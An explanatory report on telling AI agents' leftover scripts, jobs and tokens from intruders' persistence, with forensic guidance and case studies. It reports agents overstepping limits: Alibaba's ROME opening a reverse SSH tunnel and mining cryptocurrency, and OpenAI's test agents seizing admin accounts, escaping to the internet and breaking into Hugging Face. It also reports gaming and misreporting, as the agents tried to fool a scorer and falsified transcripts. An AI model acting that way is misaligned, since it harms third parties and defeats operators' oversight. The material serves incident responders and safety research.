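# Telling harmless AI agent leftovers from malicious persistence after an incident

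## Why agent leftovers and intruders' footholds look alike

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with tools for executing commands and acting on other systems. Companies and individuals use agents to write and test code, manage files, operate online services and set up recurring work. Agents can leave behind scripts, scheduled jobs, access tokens, accounts and running processes. Investigators call these traces artifacts, and the artifacts that an agent created and that outlast its work are agent residue. After a security incident, responders have to decide which artifacts are ordinary leftovers and which would let an intruder, or the agent itself, return. Inspecting the artifacts often doesn't settle this, because a harmless leftover and a deliberate way back in can be identical files or identical lines in a schedule.

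### What an agent does on a machine

UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, a 2026 set of lecture slides, describes three layers of software that every agent step passes through. The model picks the next step. The harness, the ordinary program around the model, checks whether policy allows that step and runs the tool. The operating system or an online service then does the work. Claude Code, for example, is a harness that runs Anthropic's Claude models. Nothing on the disk changes until the harness runs a tool, but one request can set off a lot of activity. In the slides' example, a user asks the agent to fix how a program handles empty searches, and the agent starts six processes.

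A session is one continuous run of an agent on a task, normally with its own identifier. A transcript is a record of each message, tool use and result in a session. Claude Code writes this record to a text file on the user's machine, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. Some products use "session" differently. In OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant examined in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026), a session is a long-lived conversation and each piece of work inside it is a "run".

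Agent leftovers resemble an intruder's footholds partly because an agent works with the user's rights and the machine's standard programs, as does an administrator or an intruder who has taken over the user's account. Anthropic notes that Claude Code can run any command its user could run, including build tools, package managers and system utilities.

### Four leftovers from one task

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why a web application sometimes fails to import customer records, and to monitor the imports for a few days. The agent writes a small script that repeats the import and compares the results. It starts a development server in the background for testing, requests a temporary token so the script can log in to the test database, and schedules a job to run the script every hour. By evening it has found the fault and changed two lines of code. The session ends, but the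 script, server, token and scheduled job remain.

Coding agents routinely create files and start background servers. In 2025 guidance on its Claude 4 models, Anthropic wrote that they may create new files, especially Python scripts, as a temporary scratchpad, and that this can improve the results. Anthropic added that users who want fewer files can tell the model to delete them at the end. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness with dedicated tools for background servers, since a development server has to keep running while the agent does other things. Such a server may start more processes, such as one that watches files for changes. To stop a server, the harness therefore signals the whole process group, waits five seconds, and then kills the server if it is still running. Stopping only the parent process could leave the others running.

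Scheduled jobs come with more safeguards, at least when the agent uses the harness's own scheduler. Claude Code's session-bound tasks stop firing when the session exits, and recurring ones expire after seven days, which Anthropic says is meant to limit how long a forgotten loop can run. But a user can move a session into the background, where its loops continue without an open terminal. The seven-day limit also covers only session-bound tasks, so if the agent adds a line to cron, the standard job scheduler on Unix-like systems, that line has no expiry date.

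Leftovers are common enough that researchers now build tests around them. *SWE-Residual* (2026) starts agents from the state left by an earlier agent that had submitted its task as complete although hidden tests still failed. The inherited state is a modified code repository in some tasks and, in others, a machine whose files, installed software and configuration the earlier agent had changed. A machine that several agents have used may therefore hold layers of residue, as each session builds on what the last one left. Agents don't reliably remove residue even when asked. *RepoClean* (2026) explicitly told agents to remove obsolete code, but in one case a DeepSeek model kept an obsolete method for saving an object's state and then added a new method for restoring it.

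### The same job under two descriptions

MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' techniques that security teams use as a shared vocabulary. The catalogue defines persistence by what a technique achieves for an adversary, which is to "keep access to systems across restarts, changed credentials, and other interruptions". (A credential is a secret or signed token that proves an identity, such as a password or an API key.) Any access, action or configuration change that does this can qualify. The entries include startup programs, new accounts, extra keys on an existing account and altered system services, most of which are normal features of an operating system. MITRE notes that people often install launch agents, the files that tell macOS to start a program at login, for software updates and other developer tasks.

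The developer's four leftovers fit this definition to different degrees. The script does nothing until something runs it. The server stops at the next restart unless someone has registered it as a service. Anyone who holds the token can access the test database while the token remains valid, and changing the developer's password may not cancel it. The scheduled job fits best because it runs code every hour with the developer's permissions and continues to do so after a restart.

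Intruders do use such jobs. MITRE's *Scheduled Task/Job* (2019) now lists nineteen groups, campaigns and malicious programs that have abused cron, including one campaign in which the intruder directed Claude Code to alter a scheduled script. MITRE's *Scheduled Job* (2021) also notes that legitimate jobs arise whenever people install software or administer a system, and it advises defenders to look for changes that match no known software or patch cycle. But the agent's hourly job matches neither, because nobody installed a product that day and no maintenance was due.

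Other rules of thumb fail in the same way. In *The Detection Gap*, a series for security analysts, the vendor Symantec compares normal and malicious scheduled tasks on Windows. A normal task has a change ticket and runs a known, signed program from an expected folder, while a malicious one has no change record and often runs something from a temporary or personal folder. The agent's job looks malicious by these criteria because it has no ticket and the script it runs is unsigned, was written by the agent minutes earlier, and sits in the developer's own directory. The criteria describe how human administrators tend to work, and agents work differently.

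Even the vocabulary overlaps. Anthropic's comparison of three ways to schedule work with Claude Code lists whether each is "persistent across restarts", and two of them are. Customers want a scheduler to do roughly what MITRE's definition of persistence describes. The difference is that MITRE's definition refers to an adversary, and a schedule doesn't show whether an adversary created it.

### Origin and present effect

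Calling an artifact "malicious" conflates its origin (who or what created it, and on whose authority) with its present effect (what it can still do, and for whom).

Whether an event counts as an incident depends partly on authority. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses a definition from federal law. An incident is an occurrence that endangers information or systems "without lawful authority", or one that violates or threatens to violate law, security policy or acceptable-use policy. An agent that exceeds its permissions can meet that definition without any intruder being involved. Gruber and Hilgert say the central question for agents is what the agent did versus what the user requested, knew or intended. To answer it, an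 investigator needs records from outside the artifact, such as the transcript, the system's logs and the developer's own account.

Judging present effect depends more on examining the item itself. For the hourly job, that means checking whether the script still exists, who can edit it, whether it downloads anything when it runs, and what the developer's account can reach. If only the developer can change the script and it only reads test data, the job gives nobody any new access. But if every user of the machine can write to the script's folder, any of them can run code with the developer's rights within the hour, even though the agent's purpose was innocent. Conversely, an intruder's job may do nothing today because it calls a server that went offline months ago. It still proves that somebody got in, and it would work again if the server came back.

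An artifact's present effect determines how urgently someone has to disable it, and its origin determines how far the search should spread. An intruder who left one job may well have left others on other machines, but a developer's forgotten job gives no reason to suspect the server next to it. A responder who knows only the effect or only the origin can still act on it, but it would be a mistake to infer the other from it.

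### Five possible origins

The simplest origin is instructed work. The developer asked for an hourly check and the agent set one up.

A similar case is a side effect of the agent's own choices. The developer in the example asked the agent to "keep an eye on" the import, and the agent chose to create a scheduled job, which the developer had never mentioned. Gruber and Hilgert propose a scale for such cases. It runs from actions the user directly instructed, through actions the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, to actions the agent initiated itself, with a further class for actions that can't be placed. They also found that the same request for a reminder sometimes led OpenClaw to create a scheduled job and sometimes to edit a file of periodic tasks, depending on what other text was in the model's context. An investigator therefore can't rule out the agent as the source of a scheduled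 job just because repeating the request doesn't produce one.

An agent may also do something nobody authorised because it helps with the task, such as logging in with a password it found or creating an account to get round a restriction. In a July 2026 incident, OpenAI's models left a test environment and broke into other systems, which OpenAI described as a by-product of their attempts to solve the test. The agent's purpose in such cases may be mundane, but the artifact it leaves is a working route into a system it was not authorised to use.

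An outsider can also direct an agent to create a foothold. An attacker can plant instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read (prompt injection), or can simply run an agent as a tool, as in the cron campaign that MITRE lists. In both cases the agent did create the artifact, and a complete, truthful transcript would confirm it. Responders who trace a job to an agent's session therefore still have to find out whose instructions the agent was following before they can treat the job as harmless.

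Finally, an intruder unconnected to the agent may have been on the same machine. The agent's leftovers then help hide the intruder's files, whether or not the intruder planned it, because one more odd script among thirty attracts little attention. People may also blame the agent for something a human did. AI Investigations' *First Hours* (2026), a playbook for incidents that involve agents, lists this as one of five hypotheses about the cause of the harm that responders should keep open. The other four are malfunction, outside manipulation, pursuit of a goal that nobody set, and operator error, such as permissions wider than anyone intended. More than one of these can be true at once. An artifact can also have more than one origin. For example, an agent may create a token for good reasons, and an intruder may find and use it three weeks later.

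### The stages of response, and two ways to get it wrong

NIST's guidance groups incident response into detect, respond and recover. In more detail, responders detect an incident, contain it, preserve the evidence, remove what the intruder or agent left, and restore normal operation. These steps overlap in practice, and responders must start preserving evidence before the earlier steps are finished.

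Detection begins with events that might indicate an incident. Nelson and colleagues write that analysts review these events and declare an incident when the events meet the organisation's criteria, and that anomalies may have benign or malicious causes. Containment keeps the incident from spreading. The standard advice is to disconnect an affected machine from the network but leave it on because, according to Portland State University's *Incident Response*, powering off destroys the contents of memory.

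With an agent there is more to lose, because killing its process destroys the context the model was working from, which AI Investigations says is often the only record of why the agent acted. In its playbook, AI Investigations recommends first revoking the agent's credentials at the services it uses, then disconnecting the network, then suspending the process, and killing it only if nothing else stops the harm. The playbook is a first version and, by its makers' account, not yet battle-tested, but the reasoning follows from how agents work. AI Investigations also warns that killing the process may not contain the incident, since scheduled tasks, cloud jobs, new accounts and secondary agents can remain active without the original agent.

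A wrong label does its damage during removal, which NIST calls eradication. This step includes deleting malicious software, disabling breached accounts and eliminating persistence mechanisms. Responders then begin recovery. They restore systems from clean backups or rebuild them, change passwords, and check that the restored systems carry no trace of the compromise.

A responder who mistakes a harmless leftover for a foothold may delete a job that the business needs, or a script that was the best evidence of what happened. Even deleting plain code goes wrong quite often. In *RepoClean*, 113 of the 200 tasks had at least one test file that passed before the clean-up, so the researchers could check whether the agents broke anything. All seven models broke something, in 115 runs altogether. In one case, a Kimi model deleted an interface that the program still required, then wrote its own test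 to confirm that the interface was gone, which passed even though the program was broken. Those repositories had tests that could expose such mistakes, but a responder who deletes an unfamiliar job from a live server usually has none.

The opposite error is to mistake a foothold for agent leftovers and leave it in place. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search for persistence, or none, leads an organisation to underestimate an incident, which can then continue unnoticed on other machines indefinitely. However, a longer investigation delays the return to normal work, and they say that every response strategy involves trade-offs of this kind. A missed foothold is also harder to notice than the deletion of a job that mattered, because people complain when a backup fails or a report doesn't arrive, but they have nothing to complain about until someone uses the foothold.

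## Published incidents in which agent activity was mistaken or missed

Three published accounts are detailed enough to show how responders traced activity to its source. At Alibaba, a team suspected a network fault or an outside intruder when its own agent was responsible. At OpenAI, responders knew that agents had caused an alert and let the agents continue. On a developer's Linux machine, a coding agent and several intruders set off alerts at the same time, and analysts had to work out which of them had run each command.

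### Alibaba's training servers

The technical report *Let It Flow* (2025) briefly describes a security incident during the development of ROME, an open-source model that developers at Alibaba built to work as an agent. They trained ROME partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns to repeat whatever earns a high score. Each attempt ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited network access, and the team's system can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once.

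Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers, including attempts to probe or reach machines on the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team treated this as a conventional security incident and suspected either misconfigured rules for outbound traffic or a break-in from outside. That was a reasonable first guess, because intruders often install miners on other people's machines, and a firewall alert shows which server sent the traffic but not who decided to send it.

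But the violations kept coming back across several training runs, with no clear pattern in time. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with its own system telemetry and with the training traces, which record what the model did in each attempt. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular attempts in which the agent called tools and ran code. In the model's logs for those attempts, the team saw the agent make the tool calls that led to the traffic.

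The match in times alone would have been weak evidence, since with thousands of sandboxes running, some attempt will overlap with almost any alert. It became convincing because it recurred and the logs showed the commands themselves.

In one instance, the agent opened a reverse tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address using SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to remote machines. A firewall can refuse connections from outside, but in a reverse tunnel the inside machine makes the connection, and whoever controls the other end can then send traffic back in. The agent also mined cryptocurrency on graphics processors meant for training. The task prompts didn't ask for either action, and neither was needed for the tasks. The team describes both as "instrumental side effects" of an agent using tools freely under reinforcement learning.

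The logs are good evidence that the agent issued the commands, but they don't establish whether an outsider caused it to. Nothing published suggests that one did, though the team doesn't identify who controlled the outside address or who received the mined currency. The team reports only that the task prompts contained no request for this activity, which doesn't rule out prompt injection through other material the agent read.

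### The alert that OpenAI let pass

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. The agents had no direct internet access and fetched software packages from Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI ran internally. Many of them logged in with the same credential, so a login didn't identify a particular agent.

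On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights on Artifactory and created two administrator accounts. The next day a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to find which services are listening. According to OpenAI, responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and as a stepping stone to other parts of the network. The responders were correct, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

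OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. One plausible explanation is that the port sweep looked like normal test activity, because a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce hacking. If so, knowing where the activity came from made it seem safer than it was.

Over the following week, the agents continued and installed plugins that let them run commands on the Artifactory server. The volume of their activity brought the server down late on 4 July. An alert on 5 July brought the responders back, and this time they found an account, repositories (stores for packages), plugins capable of running commands, and related configuration changes. Administrators also create accounts, repositories and plugins, but nobody had approved these, and together they pointed to a compromise at administrator level. The account was a form of persistence because it didn't depend on the shared credential.

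OpenAI took the server offline that day, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July it had a rebuilt server running, with the vulnerable routes blocked and no shared credential for new workloads. It resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Shortly after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the public internet through the rebuilt server.

The clean-up had dealt with the artifacts and one route in, but the agents were still looking for others. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know at the time that the message board existed or what the communication between agents meant. Other people at OpenAI did have the information about the origin. Responders had described the message board eight days before the clean-up, and around 26 May another internal team had watched an agent use it and had seen agents getting forbidden internet access.

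OpenAI has since reversed the default. When a severe alert pages its safety, security and research teams, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. On 27 June the alert was genuine and the responders knew it, so this rule would have stopped the run. OpenAI also says that the monitoring it now applies to models' written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That judgement is made in hindsight, and an earlier page would have helped only if whoever received it had acted differently from the staff on 27 June.

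### Two investigations of one break-in

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents guessed that it might hold material about their test, and between 11 and 13 July they used leaked credentials and several software flaws to break into part of its production systems.

Hugging Face's monitoring uses a language model to sort security alerts. The intrusion was discovered through a combination of signals that were each easy to ignore alone. Rob T. Lee of SANS, a security training organisation, writes that the early probing appeared as low-confidence events, each below the threshold for escalation.

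Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that an autonomous agent system had driven the attack from end to end. Its responders had seen many thousands of actions spread over short-lived sandboxes, with command channels that moved between public services. They thought the system was probably built on a security research harness. They didn't know which model it used, but considered either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted model that anyone could download. Neither was right, because the agents were running an unreleased OpenAI model and GPT-5.6 Sol inside OpenAI's own test. Hugging Face called the operator "the attacker" and reported the incident to law enforcement.

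The responders had correctly identified their attacker as an AI agent without learning whose it was. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists several signs of an AI-driven attack, including parallel execution, repeated actions and hallucinated entries in logs. Such signs can help distinguish an agent from a human at a keyboard, but they don't identify the agent's owner. They would also look much the same whether a criminal had ordered the attack or nobody had.

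They also made the leftovers harder to interpret. Lee, who co-wrote the post-mortem, says responders couldn't distinguish scattered benchmark code from real rootkits (software that hides an intruder's presence), which is why Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure. In its July disclosure, Hugging Face had written of separating genuine impact from "decoy activity", which implies an attacker trying to mislead. Lee describes an adversary that fabricates evidence "without meaning to". If both descriptions cover some of the same files, learning where those files came from changed what responders thought they were for.

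OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual identity-related requests connected with Artifactory. Agents had regained administrator access that day, using key material that earlier agents had left behind. Responders linked the alert to ExploitGym and began stopping the evaluations within six hours. At first they saw no connection with Hugging Face.

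The connection came from a storage account at an outside service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. Agents had been keeping data and tools in the account. On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved from it and asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response because its intruder had taken the same ones. Willison (2026) reconstructs the exchange in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, drawing on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. In that account, OpenAI learned from Hugging Face's reply that the two incidents were one.

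Two intruders can hold the same stolen credential, and OpenAI says only that this match made a common incident possible. Hugging Face also reported finding the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its evidence, along with the same Organization 1 account. The hostname was much stronger evidence because it belonged to a particular server at OpenAI. On 16 July Hugging Face had either not yet found the hostname or not recognised whose it was, and an outsider was unlikely to recognise the name of an internal package server. Neither company could have made the match alone because each had only half of the information needed.

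The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gave an early estimate that OpenAI took at least a week after the first bad behaviour to realise its models were responsible. OpenAI's later report shows that it missed chances over a longer period. Its staff linked misuse of Artifactory to ExploitGym 23 days before they linked ExploitGym to Hugging Face.

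The same report warns against grouping everything that OpenAI's agents left on Hugging Face into one incident. On 26 May, agents in unrelated research had used exposed user tokens to create a repository there and set up a small web proxy. OpenAI has no evidence linking this to the July break-in. An investigator who found the proxy in July could have correctly attributed it to OpenAI's agents and still assigned it to the wrong incident.

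### What the agents wanted

Establishing why the agents had broken in took longer, and the answer depended on the records used. Hugging Face rebuilt its account from about 17,600 recovered actions. In a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the company said it believed "the agent" had been trying to cheat the test by stealing the solutions. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on that account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". His evidence was that every destructive request it made to the cloud service carried a setting that simulates the action without performing it. The setting shows caution, but a careful human intruder might also use it, so it is weak evidence of who was behind the attack.

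Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the secret strings that counted as answers. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts to check how they had got the strings, so they looked for ways to fool it.

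The three researchers had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools they call "often-unreliable" to get through the material. Agents had also falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated. Even so, their evidence about motive is better than Hugging Face's, because the transcripts include the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had only a record of their actions. The revised motive made little difference to Hugging Face's immediate work, since it had to replace the stolen credentials regardless. It matters more to OpenAI, which has to stop its models from doing this again.

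### One machine, one coding agent and several intruders

The security company Huntress started its investigation with less information than OpenAI or Hugging Face had. Its two-part account, *Codex Red*, describes a developer who was using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build two web applications on a Linux machine. On 19 March 2026, the developer complained to Codex that the machine's fans were very loud. The cause was a cryptocurrency miner that had been running since the machine started, under the name of a standard Linux login service. Somebody had compiled the miner in August 2024, which suggests it was left over from an older break-in.

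Codex didn't find the miner. It suggested limiting the processor's speed, and the fans went quiet after the developer did so. The developer told Codex that the problem was resolved. The miner kept running, and the harmless change had made a real foothold harder to notice.

The developer later installed Huntress's monitoring software, which records the commands and processes on a machine. Alerts appeared almost at once, some about the intruders and others about Codex. One Codex alert came from the agent only checking whether one of the developer's applications was responding, but an intruder might run the same command to find out which services a machine offers. The command also looked like an intruder's because it packed several operations into one line and suppressed their output.

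To separate the two, analysts read Codex's session logs and chat history and matched the timestamps to the commands they had recorded. The chat showed that a check that looked like reconnaissance was part of a health check the developer had requested. The command also referred to a file in Codex's own folder, which gave the analysts a reason to look there. Huntress calls this context essential and says collecting it took a lot of time. Meanwhile, the developer was asking Codex to audit the machine and remove malware, which produced more commands of the kind that security tools flag.

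Analysts then sorted the malicious activity into groups by comparing the servers, payments and methods involved. Huntress labels the old miner Actor A. Actor B ran a second miner on a different mining pool, and also sold the machine's bandwidth and the use of its internet address. Actor C stole credentials. C's methods differed from B's, but both used the same server, so Huntress thinks they were probably affiliated and says only that "at least two" intruders were present.

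Huntress counts eight persistence mechanisms, including cron entries, background services, scripts that monitor other programs, and udev rules, which Linux uses to run something when a device or network connection changes. That count is uncertain because Huntress lists only seven in its breakdown. It also attributes all seven to Actor B there, but describes the udev rules as Actor C's work in its narrative. Either way, the intruders had many ways to return. One cron file was named "auto-upgrade" to look like routine system maintenance, so an artifact's name was not a reliable guide to its origin.

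Codex removed one miner and some scheduled jobs, but it was running without administrator rights and probably couldn't inspect the system-wide places where other jobs and rules were stored. During the cleanup, Actor B's software was installing new ways back in. A developer who relied on Codex's view of the machine would have concluded that the intrusion was over.

On 6 April the intruders returned and deleted more than 40 log files. Huntress's software recorded each deletion, but the contents were gone. Analysts had only what they had captured since the installation and the few logs that survived, and they couldn't tell how the intruders had first got in.

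On 16 April, the same intruder infected the rebuilt machine again. The activity was consistent with an attack on a known flaw in the web framework used by one of the developer's applications, which the developer had built by prompting an AI. Nobody had patched the flaw before putting the machine back into use. If Huntress is right, the most dangerous thing the AI had left on the machine was the application itself, which nobody would have thought of as a leftover because it was the intended product.

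Huntress concludes that customers need both monitoring and human analysts, and it sells both. Its evidence supports the narrower point that the analysts would have struggled to tell the agent's commands from the intruders' without both Huntress's own recordings and Codex's logs.

### Comparing origin and present effect

Alibaba's team was wrong at first about what had opened the tunnel, but the tunnel needed closing either way. Learning that the agent was responsible led the team to search the logs of its whole dataset for other unsafe behaviour.

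On 27 June, OpenAI's responders correctly identified the origin of the agent activity but underestimated its effect. On 5 July they recognised how serious the effect was, removed it, and restarted the tests that had caused it. Hugging Face contained its intrusion without knowing the origin. But only OpenAI could switch the agents off, and the agents kept attacking OpenAI's own systems until 19 July.

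In these incidents, tracing an action to an agent showed it was harmless only when somebody had asked for the action. The suspicious Codex command was rightly cleared because the developer had requested the health check. At Alibaba, tracing the tunnel to ROME revealed a new problem, because nobody had asked for one. Nobody had asked OpenAI's agents for administrator accounts either, but tracing the action to them may have reassured people who should have been alarmed.

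In all three cases, responders traced the activity by matching two sets of records. At Alibaba and Huntress, they matched the records mainly by time. In the OpenAI and Hugging Face case, they used a pair of credentials, a hostname and a storage account. Specific identifiers like these are stronger evidence than matching times, particularly when thousands of agents are running at once, but responders can use them only if both sides have kept them and are willing to compare them.

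### How often agents behave like this

A larger collection, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, assembled them for its May 2026 report on risks at the leading AI companies, which came out before the break-in at Hugging Face. Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach (the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and some deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look.

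The collection is good evidence that such behaviour recurs. It covers models from more than one company, and METR excluded tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. But it doesn't show how often agents leave working footholds behind, because it includes all kinds of actions against users' intentions, such as faking results and cheating on tests.

METR's collection also can't show how common those actions are. METR drew 18 of the incidents from its own evaluations, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. It chose the 18 as the most interesting from a quick review of more than 100 cheating solutions. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's published reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. This split probably reflects which companies publish detailed reports more than whose agents misbehave most. Alibaba's incident is missing even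 though *Let It Flow* had been public for months, perhaps because METR included only incidents described in enough detail. METR also says that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

None of the agents in the 44 incidents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of them. That conclusion may call for some caution, because routine monitoring caught OpenAI's agents on 27 June, but the people who read the alert decided the run could continue.

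The three detailed cases don't establish a rate either. Alibaba's team doesn't report how many training attempts produced violations, and Huntress describes a single machine. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched used the message board, but this was in a hacking test with reduced safeguards and some impossible tasks. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents' tendency to compromise systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the harness and instructions of its commercial products, so a rate from one setting can't be applied to the other.

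Published incidents are also an unrepresentative sample. Companies write up cases of confusion that somebody eventually resolved, while an attacker's foothold that responders mistook for agent leftovers may never be discovered. METR wants AI companies to log agents' misbehaviour systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst cases. That would give a better count of incidents, but calculating a rate would also require the number of sessions in which nothing went wrong.

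## What an agent's own files reveal about what it did

Alibaba's team and Huntress's analysts worked out who had run a command partly by reading records the agent's own software had kept. The contents of these records vary by product. The most detailed public catalogue of them covers OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. Gruber and Hilgert compiled it by identifying which of OpenClaw's files change when a user or the agent acts. With this catalogue, a responder can often trace a scheduled job back to the message that led to it, although some of the files needed disappear within a day or so.

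### Isolating the traces of one action

Gruber and Hilgert first read OpenClaw's source code to learn where it could store data. Then, on a virtual machine running Debian Linux, they performed one action at a time, such as installing OpenClaw, configuring it, sending it text and voice messages, adding calendar events, and having it start subagents, which are helper agents that take on part of a task. After each action they saved an image of the whole disk. A script compared each image with the previous one and listed every file that had appeared, disappeared, or changed its name, contents or timestamps. The researchers filtered out the operating system's background activity, opened the remaining files, and compared them with what they had sent to OpenClaw.

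The study is good evidence of which file goes with which action, because only one deliberate action happened between one disk image and the next. A responder usually has a single image from after the incident, with months of mixed activity on it. The catalogue still helps, because the same version of OpenClaw puts the same kind of record in the same place on other machines. But the study covered only data on disk, on one operating system, and didn't test how long the traces last in ordinary use.

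### What OpenClaw keeps

Nearly all of OpenClaw's data sits in one hidden folder in the user's home directory. Gruber and Hilgert found the session transcripts to be the richest source. Each transcript is a text file with one entry per line, and each entry includes its own identifier and the previous entry's. When the agent uses a tool, one entry records the tool's name and the exact arguments. A later entry repeats the call's identifier and adds the result, which for a shell command can include the exit code and how long the command ran.

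If the agent wrote a script with its file tools, the transcript contains the script's original text. A responder can compare that text with the script on disk. If they differ, something other than the file tools changed the script, possibly the developer, an intruder, or a shell command that the agent ran later.

The configuration files list the agent's model, its messaging channels and its permissions. OpenClaw keeps earlier versions as backups, so an investigator can use the last backup before an event to estimate what the agent was allowed to do at the time. The same folder contains API keys and messaging tokens. Anyone who copies the folder as evidence also copies these credentials, which may still work.

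OpenClaw's memory is mostly plain text. The agent has instructions to read a daily log at the start of a session, and OpenClaw inserts a file of longer-lasting facts into the model's prompt. A memory entry can explain an action that no recent message accounts for. Establishing who wrote the entry is harder, because the transcript records changes made through the agent's file tools but not a user's direct edits.

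The operating system's records don't always show what the agent did either. In a July 2026 investigation of a developer's Mac, the security company Elastic saw a standard copying utility, not the Claude Code process, write to one of Claude Code's memory files. Elastic thinks the agent may have been updating its own memory through a shell.

Each subagent has its own transcript, in which the parent agent's instructions appear as if a user had typed them. Someone who opened only that file could conclude that a person had asked for the work. The parent's transcript shows that the instructions came from the parent agent, because it contains the call that started the subagent and the identifier of the subagent's session.

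Some of these records last much longer than others. The table combines Gruber and Hilgert's findings with *Cron jobs (Gateway scheduler)*, the OpenClaw documentation for versions that kept scheduled jobs in ordinary files.

| Record | What it holds | How long it lasts by default |
|---|---|---|
| Session transcript | Messages, tool calls, results, some reasoning | Deleting a session only renames the file |
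| Runtime logs | Start and end of each tool call, tools on offer | OpenClaw deletes files older than 24 hours when its logger starts |
| Configuration backups | Earlier models, channels and permissions | Several past versions remain |
| Job definition | Schedule and task | One-time jobs disappear after they succeed |
| Job run log | Time and outcome of each run | Above about 2 MB, only the newest 2,000 lines remain |
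| Sessions of separate job runs | What the agent did on each run | 24 hours |
| Subagent register | Task, start and end of each subagent | An hour or less under some settings |

The logger starts whenever OpenClaw does. A responder who restarts the assistant to see whether it still works may therefore delete the older logs.

### From a scheduled job back to a message

Suppose the developer with the failing imports had used OpenClaw, and a responder found the hourly check in its scheduler. The job's definition contains its identifier, name, schedule and task, and sometimes the agent that should run it. The documented fields don't include who requested the job, but if the agent tied it to the conversation in which it was created, the definition also contains that session's key.

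The run log is a separate file named after the job's identifier. It shows when the job ran and whether it succeeded. If the job runs in isolation, each run is a fresh agent session, and OpenClaw puts the job's identifier and name at the start of the prompt "for traceability". The responder can use the identifier to find the transcripts of those runs and see which commands the agent executed. A job that runs in the main session may leave traces in the main transcript instead.

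To find out why the job exists, the responder searches the older transcripts for the tool call that created it, with the same name, schedule and task. They then trace the entries back from that call to the last user message before it. If the message came through Telegram, its header gives the sender's display name, username and account number, as well as the time.

Most links in this chain are fairly strong because they depend on matching identifiers. The link between the user's message and the tool call is weaker. The message came first, but somebody has to read both and judge whether it prompted the call. The Telegram header also identifies only an account, which an intruder may have been using.

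Some records also disappear over time. A responder who arrives after a week could find 168 entries in an hourly job's run log but transcripts for only the last day of runs. They would know that the job ran all week, but would have to infer what the earlier runs did from the job's definition, which somebody may have edited since.

OpenClaw has also changed its storage since the study. According to OpenClaw's *How automations work*, a shared database holds job definitions and run history. OpenClaw also now keeps session records and transcripts in a database for each agent. An upgrade command imports the old job files and adds ".migrated" to their names, and OpenClaw then ignores any edits to them. A responder who works from the study's list of paths could delete a job from an old file and believe it was gone while it kept running from the database.

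The newer scheduler can also run a shell command directly, without starting a model. Setting up such a job requires administrator rights in OpenClaw, and the limits on the agent's own shell commands don't apply to it. OpenClaw records each run in the job's history, but there is no reasoning or agent session because no model took part. A responder who expects every scheduled job to have an agent transcript might mistake its absence for a sign of tampering.

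### How much the agent decided for itself

Once investigators know the sequence of events, they can place the hourly job on Gruber and Hilgert's scale. The job is interpretively derived, because the developer asked the agent to "keep an eye on" the imports and the agent chose the method and the interval. It would have been directly instructed if the developer had asked for an hourly check, and autonomously initiated if the agent had set it up during a routine periodic check without a request. If the transcript is missing or ambiguous, the action is indeterminate.

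Gruber and Hilgert separate this classification from recovering the facts because it is an interpretation. Two investigators could agree on every entry in a transcript and still disagree about whether "keep an eye on" was a request for a scheduled job.

The scale measures how closely an action followed from a request, not whether the requester had the right to make it. An intruder who has taken over the developer's Telegram account can directly instruct the agent to create a job. The scale also has no class for instructions that an attacker planted in a web page. An investigator can sometimes spot these because the transcript records web content as a tool result and the user's words as a user message. But if the agent saved the planted text to its memory and acted on it days later, the investigator also has to trace the memory entry.

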